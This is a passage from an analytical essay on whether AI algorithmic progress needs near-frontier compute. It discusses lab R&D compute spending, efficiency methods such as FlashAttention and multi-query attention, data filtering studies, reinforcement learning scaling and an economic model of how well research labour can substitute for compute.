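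The clearest candidate for an improvement that small experiments could miss is the Chinchilla recipe, which brings almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP. Ho gives two examples, teaching GPT-2 to reason step by step and learning from human ratings. Both are plausible, but they rest on his judgement rather than on experimental results.

The optimizer studies show how a team can miss a good idea because of how it runs its tests. A group that tested Muon at 1.2 billion parameters with the wrong settings might have rejected it, even though that is a fairly large test. The fixed-size version starts slightly behind ordinary Muon and overtakes it late in training, so a team that stopped its experiments early to save compute could have dropped it. Wen and colleagues suggest that another study ranked Muon below simpler methods because it ran mostly on one to eight H100s and processed less text in each training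 step, which suits the simpler methods. Limited hardware may therefore have affected which method looked best in that study.

More compute helps with all of these problems, but so do better tuning rules and running small experiments more patiently. These problems are therefore a weaker argument for near-frontier testing than an innovation whose benefit can't be detected below a certain scale.

### How laboratories divide their compute

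Spending figures indicate how much experimentation companies pay for. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. The reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

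The final training runs of the models OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025 cost about $500 million. Most of this went to GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The top of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

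| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it. OpenAI's total has since grown, and Epoch AI cites a projection of $9 billion for 2025. That year OpenAI released GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the share that went to final runs may have fallen further.

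The other 90% of OpenAI's spending covers synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as testing algorithms. The 90% is also a share of dollars, not operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. If experiments were half as efficient, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17% of the operations.

The figures also don't show how large the experiments were. The remaining $4.5 billion could pay for nine runs as large as all the final runs combined, which would fit the near-frontier view, or for 9,000 runs a thousandth of that size, which would fit Greenblatt's argument. OpenAI's very large de-risking runs suggest that at least some of its experiments are near-frontier in size.

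Companies under commercial pressure would probably not spend billions of dollars on large experiments if small tests gave the same results, so the spending is evidence that the experiments are valuable. It is much weaker evidence that progress would stop without them. A company keeps buying experiments as long as the next one seems worth its price, and as its budget grows it will pay for many that save a little time or reduce a small risk. Some of the spending also goes to repeating tests that competitors have run but not published. To learn how much experimental compute is necessary for progress, we would have to see what a capable team achieves with much less of it, and total spending at companies with growing budgets can't show that.

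## Improvements that help at any scale

Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no training compute, and many others help small models as well as large ones. How an innovation works often indicates whether its benefit should grow with scale and whether confirming that benefit requires a large experiment.

### Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings

A neural network passes lists of numbers from layer to layer, and training becomes unstable if the numbers grow or shrink too much. Layer normalisation takes the list for one token, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. The list (1, 3, 5, 7) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so it becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The list (100, 300, 500, 700) gives the same result. The network then rescales the numbers with parameters it learns in training.

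Batch normalisation, an older method, computes the mean and variance across a batch of training examples, so its results are unreliable when batches vary in size. Layer normalisation avoids this problem by using only the numbers from a single input. Sanderson and colleagues base their estimate of its gain on a 2016 test in which an LSTM with layer normalisation needed about 60% of the usual training steps.

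Networks of every size have this problem, so the remedy should help small models too. It also takes little compute, needing only a few operations per number, while the main layers of a large model need thousands. The benefit might still grow somewhat with the number of layers, since drift can occur at more points.

Rotary embeddings let attention take word order into account. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, which determines how much of the other token's value to use. These scores ignore word order unless the network adds information about position. The original transformer did this by adding a pattern of numbers for each position, up to a fixed maximum length.

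Rotary embeddings instead treat the numbers in each query and key as pairs, like points on a plane, and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per position. A query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, a difference of 30. At positions 107 and 104, the difference is again 30 degrees. The score therefore reflects how far apart the tokens are, regardless of where they appear in the text. The rotation adds no parameters and very little arithmetic. Every language model has to represent word order, so nothing in this mechanism requires a large model, although the benefit may depend on text length.

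### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention but moves much less data. A text of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores for each attention head. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of GPT-2 with 16 heads on batches of 64 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. At two bytes per score, the tables for one layer take up about 2.1 gigabytes. The test used an A100 chip, which has only about 20 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. Its main memory is much larger but moves data about ten times more slowly.

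The standard method writes the whole table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights and reads those back. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused during these transfers. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in fast memory and finishes the work on each block there.

Each weight depends on a sum over a whole row of the table, but FlashAttention processes the row one block at a time. It therefore keeps a running total and the largest score so far. Suppose a row's scores are 1 and 2 in one block and 4 in the next. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the total is e^(1−2) + e^0 ≈ 1.37. The next block raises the largest score to 4, so the method multiplies the old total by e^(2−4), which gives 0.185, and adds e^0 = 1 to get 1.185. The standard method would get the same total from the whole row.

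Training needs the weights a second time, to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard method and still finishes much sooner:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

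Compute-equivalent gain counts operations, so it misses this improvement. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still benefit because it could train more models in the same time. An engineer can also confirm the speed-up in seconds.

Attention is only part of training, so the overall gain is smaller. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large on texts of 512 tokens 15% faster than the existing speed record, and GPT-2 on texts of about 1,000 tokens up to three times faster than common implementations. The speedup depends on the code used for comparison as well as the length of the text, because engineers had already tuned the code behind the BERT record for speed.

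FlashAttention's gain shouldn't grow steadily with training compute, because the method matters less in wider models and more with longer texts. In a standard transformer that represents each of a text's N tokens with d numbers, calculating and applying the attention scores takes roughly N/(6d) times as much arithmetic as everything else. That is 17% when N and d are both 1,024, as in the GPT-2 test. If d rises to 12,288, the figure falls to 1.4% for texts of the same length but rises to about 140% for texts of 100,000 tokens.

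### Memory savings from multi-query attention

With ordinary attention, the keys and values that a model stores while it generates text take up

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. Multi-query attention divides the total by the number of heads. The table compares the large model from the earlier example with a small one, again for a text of 2,000 tokens at two bytes per number:

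| | Small model: 12 layers, 12 heads of 64 numbers | Large model: 96 layers, 96 heads of 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 74 MB | 9.4 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 6 MB | 98 MB |

The small model saves 68 megabytes, which hardly matters on a modern chip. The large model saves over 9 gigabytes per text. A chip with 40 gigabytes free could hold four texts for the large model with ordinary attention and about 400 with multi-query attention. Handling many texts at once is much more efficient, because the chip can read the model's parameters from memory once and use them for every text. The method therefore becomes more valuable with scale, as expected from the formula.

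The formula can't predict how much quality the model loses. In Noam Shazeer's 2019 translation test, multi-query attention scored 28.5 BLEU against 28.4 for ordinary attention, but it was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how later methods recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Grouped-query attention shares keys and values among only some of the heads, and latent attention stores them in compressed form.

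### AlphaEvolve's search for faster code

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for further changes.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to an operation used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. The operation multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) by splitting them into tiles, and its speed depends on the tile size. AlphaEvolve proposed rules for choosing the size, and the team timed them on Google's own chips. They used half of a collection of realistic matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the results. The rules change only how the chip divides the work, so the team could test each one without training a model.

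Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system's best rule for dividing up a matrix multiplication made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. Doubling training speed would take about 70 gains of 1%. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

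Some outside companies have gained much more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress update, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and that the chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up the training and use of its models of atomic forces about fourfold. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's code. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training.

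### OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix multiplication, so a much faster method could in principle speed up almost everything. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method.

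In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can be as low as 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can go lower. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI also wrote the November result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. These discoveries required no training experiments. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the results in OpenAI's collection each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average. This excludes the compute used to train the model.

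In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 2.25 as desired, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with matrix size, and a method may take a large constant multiple of n^2.25 operations. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so a constant of 1,000 would cancel the saving at this size, and the actual constants are far larger.

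Nobody has reported a practical training speed-up from these results. Maier writes that they would not change practical computing, and 凤凰网 notes that they do not directly make existing GPUs faster.

OpenAI's paper puts the lower limit at n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so at 10,000 rows it would allow a practical method with up to 2,000 times fewer multiplications than the ordinary one. Such a method might not save much time, though. Dao and colleagues note that many approximate forms of attention reduced the arithmetic without running any faster, because their inventors ignored the time spent moving data.

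### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the main example of a strong model trained on restricted hardware. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and learned from about 15.6 trillion. The 6ND rule gives their training compute:

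DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama therefore took about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The ratio of chip time is almost the same, with 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama and 2.788 million H800 hours for DeepSeek-V3. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips.

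Dividing compute by chip time gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip for DeepSeek and 340 trillion for Meta. Both are about a third of the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's saving therefore came from doing fewer operations, almost entirely because its model uses about one-eleventh as many parameters per token as Meta's. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. That probably helped make up for the slower connections.

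Sanderson and colleagues see DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that progress can continue on restricted hardware. The model performed at least as well as Llama, so they conclude that better algorithms could still improve AI if growth in compute suddenly stopped. Josephson agrees that the model shows meaningful progress under hardware limits. But he stresses that its most important methods work best at scale, and argues that export controls will slow the discovery and testing of such methods. The study itself quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

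These readings are compatible, because a company can have restricted hardware and still train large models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with over 300 times the 10^22 FLOP at which Tian and colleagues predicted a sevenfold gain from a mixture of experts. A leading company whose supply of chips had stopped growing in 2024 could still have gotten the full benefit of DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek-V3 is much weaker evidence about what a small laboratory could do with a thousandth of the compute.

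The 11-fold gap also overstates how much researchers learned between the two models. Google researchers had published the Switch Transformer in 2021, so Meta could have trained a mixture of experts but chose a dense model. The models' training data differed too. The 2.788 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so they don't measure how much compute it took to find or refine the methods.

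### How far these gains could go

Gains from using chips better have a limit. As Byrnes points out, a company can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a number in less than one bit. A training run that reaches a third of an H100's 16-bit peak could become at most three times as fast with the same number format. Switching to 8-bit numbers could double that to six times. The five orders of magnitude of software progress in Ho's and Davidson's forecasts would be a gain of 100,000x.

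Some methods may also be close to their limits. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can have memory traffic that grows more slowly than FlashAttention's at every size of fast memory. Engineers can still reduce the constant factor, as they have with AlphaEvolve.

Progress of this kind may be hard to see while companies keep buying chips. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' speed, drops to 40% after adding more chips, and returns to 60% through clever engineering. With a fixed stock of chips, the same effort could raise efficiency instead, up to the limit. Byrnes guesses that such work could bring about 20x over a careless first version, but only about 3x once engineers have made the easy improvements.

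Improvements in how a network learns have no known limit of this kind, but their gains don't always multiply. In the Chicago experiments, layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a 3.48x gain in the smaller model, close to the 3.65x expected from multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that the combined gain of a whole transformer fell far short of the product of the separate gains. Some methods increase each other's gains. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, notes that sharing keys and values among heads reduces the data that FlashAttention has to move, which increases its savings.

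Leading companies already use most of the methods described here, so the supply of new improvements matters more than the size of the old ones. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. If the gains multiplied fully, 13 improvements of 1.2x would bring a tenfold gain and 63 would bring five orders of magnitude. Amodei doesn't say how many such gains companies find, and he includes gains from better use of hardware, which are subject to the limits described above.

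In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes shows how much such gains have added up to in a small model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5 and better use of hardware 2.5.

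Measuring by chip speed instead of price gives a smaller total. GPT-2 used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, and nanochat used eight H100s for three hours. At the chips' peak 16-bit speeds, GPT-2's run could have performed about 28 times as many operations as nanochat's. Both models are transformers, so neither total includes gains from the switch from LSTMs. The total based on price corresponds to growth of 93% a year and the one based on chip speed to 61%, both including gains from better data. If better data accounts for 8x, the remaining growth is 43% or 20% a year.

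## Better data and reinforcement learning as sources of progress

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction measures progress from better network designs, but it includes only a rough guess for better data and leaves out later stages of training. If most of the recent progress came from data or later training, evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute only partly establishes whether algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute.

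Recent releases suggest that better data and reinforcement learning also matter. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

### Millidge's argument that progress is mostly data

Forecasters tend to call any progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks this label is misleading because much of the progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but far better performance. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people use to test models. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data to AI companies,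 each have about $1 billion in annual revenue.

These examples don't measure how much progress came from better data. Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, so comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. When readers of the essay discussed Gundlach and colleagues' results, a coauthor replied that the study measured gains in loss, not test scores, and did not show that better data accounted for all of the difference. Loss and test scores can reflect different improvements. A model trained on mathematics problems may do much better on a mathematics test without predicting ordinary web text any better.

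To compare the effects of data and training recipes directly, Millidge proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each period, using the same compute. He expected the data to matter more.

### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published a similar experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

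Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 FLOP each, and ran further experiments at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. They couldn't compare losses because the training data differed, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. To convert scores into compute, they took the score an older version reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which a newer version matched it.

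| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Newer recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both together | 1.57x | about 15x |

The two separate totals are for a budget of 10^19 FLOP, and the 15x comes from compounding the joint rate over six years.

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. A rule in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score explains 88% of the variation among the 49 combinations. The other 12% includes noise and interactions between recipes and datasets.

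However, the compute gains don't multiply. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, about three times the joint gain, so at least one of the separate figures must overstate what its change adds once the other is in place. The data gain is still clearly the larger of the two in this experiment.

The results are noisy. Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, although the tests across budgets used at least three runs per point. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and worse at the largest. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of its text resembles the OLMES questions. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they think the recipe gains are more uncertain than their error bars indicate.

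The experiment also leaves out the switches to the transformer and to the Chinchilla recipe, which account for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and Patel and Han found the best split between model size and data for every combination, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla recipe. The 3.7x is therefore best compared with the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-independent innovations, which is fairly close.

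Patel and Han warn that they may have missed much of the value of newer recipes. Many changes to model design are meant to keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such changes may bring almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP and still be necessary at 10^25. Patel and Han also suspect that better data matters less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing much.

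### How data gains change with scale

Filtering improves the average quality of the training text but leaves less of it. The reduction does not matter in a small training run, which ends before it has used all the filtered text. A longer run has to repeat the text, and the model learns less with each repetition.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that the benefit of filtering depended on compute in models trained on images and captions. One popular filter, which kept about 10% of the data, helped when compute was scarce. But by the time the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times, training on the unfiltered data gave better results.

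In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found the same reversal in language models. They compared a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of various sizes until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text, and longer training showed no sign of closing the gap with most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text when trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from added documents with randomly shuffled words.

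Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text will overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This extrapolates very far from their experiments, in which a model with a billion parameters needed about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP, before the unfiltered text did better. They also tested only dense transformers, without synthetic data or later training.

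If the prediction is roughly right, filtering still helps at today's largest scales, though probably less than in Patel and Han's small models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep that benefit and would never reach the scale at which filtering becomes useless. This kind of progress therefore depends less on growing compute than progress from the transformer did.

Other data improvements become more valuable with scale. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Patel and Han's runs needed roughly 6 billion tokens at the largest budget, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were enough. Training Llama 3.1 405B on OpenWebText would have required repeating it about 1,700 times, so a model of that size would gain far more from switching to a much larger dataset. For this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs.

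The content of the training data can also change how quickly a model improves as compute increases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing text about a chosen subject made the models' loss on that subject fall more slowly with compute, so the extra compute needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data grew with scale. Adding useful text about a neglected subject might instead produce a benefit that grows with scale.

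### Testing data choices cheaply

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview recorded before Patel and Han published their results, Greenblatt argues that most improvements in pretraining data came from research on selecting and cleaning web text. He regards the move from OpenWebText to newer collections as an algorithmic improvement "that you can study with some GPUs". Automated researchers could train small models on different selections of data and keep whichever worked best. Patel and Han accept that their result is compatible with much faster progress on data once AI systems do the research.

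In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which data is best for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text. Comparing two collections with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better one for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the compute. Fitting scaling laws to several model sizes was no more efficient than ranking the collections at one small size.

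These results support Greenblatt, although a billion-parameter model is small by current standards. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small changes in the learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets in small models. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a researcher who tested only the smallest model would have chosen the wrong data for the largest. Neither problem requires near-frontier experiments, because better tuning deals with the first, and tests at several model sizes and training lengths revealed the second.

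Tests that need little compute help only if there is better data to select or make. Patel thinks human experts have been essential, and doubts that OpenAI could have made GPT-3.5 much better at programming without them. Greenblatt replies that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that AI systems now do much of the work of building training tasks. Patel answers that an input can be indispensable even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as oil does in the economy.

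Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects data quality to become harder to improve once AI systems surpass human experts. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring data closer to the best that people can produce. Beyond that level, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, which takes scarce compute. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping progress from accelerating, because each improvement would be harder than the last by roughly the same proportion. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much harder the improvements become.

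### What reasoning models were worth

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes out its working on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. Training then makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known model trained this way, o1, in 2024.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models by fitting a curve that relates the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute as it actually used to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, their estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central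 value of about 10x. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

Part of the gain comes from letting the model write much longer answers. In the Claude models, training and extended thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3x each if the total gain is 10x. But extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens per answer by 10 to 20. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the compute for those extra tokens from training or experiments.

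The pairings are also partly guesswork. Ho and Berg had to assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. And the estimate covers only models that were already large, so it can't show whether the gain would have been smaller with less pretraining.

### How reinforcement learning methods scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They described each run with the formula

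R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that are correct, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows, M is the compute needed for half the possible improvement, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer, for instance, increased A from 0.52 to 0.61. A higher ceiling makes a gain depend on scale even if nothing else changes. Suppose two methods have these ceilings and both start at 0.30, with B = 1 and M = 4,000 GPU-hours:

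| GPU-hours with the old method | GPU-hours the new method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 660 | 1.5x |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 1.8x |
| 16,000 | 5,250 | 3.0x |
| 100,000 | 8,600 | 11.6x |

Once the new method passes 0.52, the old one can't match it with any amount of compute.

In reinforcement learning runs by Khatri and colleagues, some methods that looked better at first fell behind later. Allowing longer answers or processing more problems in each training step slowed early progress but raised the final score. Ho cites these experiments as evidence that progress in reinforcement learning also depends on scale. However, many of the changes mainly affected how quickly a run approached its performance ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed individual changes from their final recipe, most versions still reached a similar ceiling, which suggests that some of the changes solve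 the same problem.

The methods that work best at large scale can often be identified early. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and accurately predicted its progress up to 100,000. That forecast only doubled the compute, while OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered factors of 1,000 and more. A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable ones in programming and planning. It also notes that performance usually levels off late, beyond the reach of most training runs. Early results may therefore be a poor guide to a method's ceiling, which matters most at large scale.

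Large gains may also be possible without extra compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a form of self-distillation that gives the model feedback on every token instead of once per attempt, and reaches similar reasoning ability with 10 to 100 times less compute.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and each has a 10% chance of being correct, at least one succeeds 81% of the time. That falls to 15% if each attempt has a 1% chance, and to under 2% if each has a 0.1% chance. If all 16 attempts fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so a weak model could waste most of its training.

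*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) shows that training can fail badly in a weak model. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.2 to 74.6 on a mathematics test, while one with half a billion started at 23.4 and collapsed under the same method. The method had no correct answers to check against and based its rewards on the model's own output. The small model often produced no correct answers at all, so it learned from its mistakes as if they were right. Its failure doesn't show that training with a reliable checker would also fail.

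*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. A model of the same size that learned by imitating the answers of R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, scored 72.6. Small models may therefore benefit more from imitating a large model than from direct reinforcement learning. Imitation still requires compute because somebody has to train the large model first.

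Other teams soon did better with even smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi that scored 56.4 after reinforcement learning, slightly above the 55.5 of DeepSeek's imitation-trained model of that size. Two other teams started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 43.3 and 36.7, so results vary a lot with the training method. Khatri and colleagues also cite a project that achieved large gains with only 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can clearly work in small models, but larger ones may gain more from it. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

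What a model learned in pretraining may matter as much as its size. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had been pretrained on a lot of relevant material, kept improving on mathematics and science with few examples or unreliable rewards. Llama models soon stopped improving and memorised answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve if given many attempts, although researchers disagree about whether this holds in every field. Better pretraining data could therefore let reinforcement learning start to work with less compute.

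Greenblatt and Patel disagree about how much compute the discovery required. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have obtained interesting mathematics results by training GPT-3 this way, and that a model with a billion parameters might be enough to demonstrate the idea. Patel objects that many people were trying to make models reason in 2022, and that it worked only after much more compute became available. Greenblatt answers that bugs and poorly chosen settings held them back, and that plentiful compute helps compensate for such mistakes. A successful demonstration on a small model from 2026 wouldn't settle the disagreement, because that model would have learned from much better data than GPT-3 did.

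In August 2026, Forethought wrote that no study had measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. A clean experiment would be difficult for two reasons. Reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training, and its main benefit may be on unfamiliar tasks, where nobody has proposed a clear way to measure it.

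## Whether more AI researchers can make up for fixed experiment compute

Greenblatt and Patel disagree about whether better research work in 2022 could have achieved what extra compute achieved later. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another, as when a factory partly makes up for a shortage of machines by hiring more workers. An automated AI company with a fixed stock of chips would have far more research labour than any company has had before, but no more compute for experiments. How fast it progressed would depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

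### A ceiling on the speed of research

In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson applies a standard economic formula to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of either limits how much progress comes from adding more of the other.

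Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and Y all equal 1 today. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4 that limit is 0.5^(−2.5), so the company can't progress more than about 5.7 times as fast as today, however many researchers it adds. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which keeps growing without limit as labour grows.

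| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
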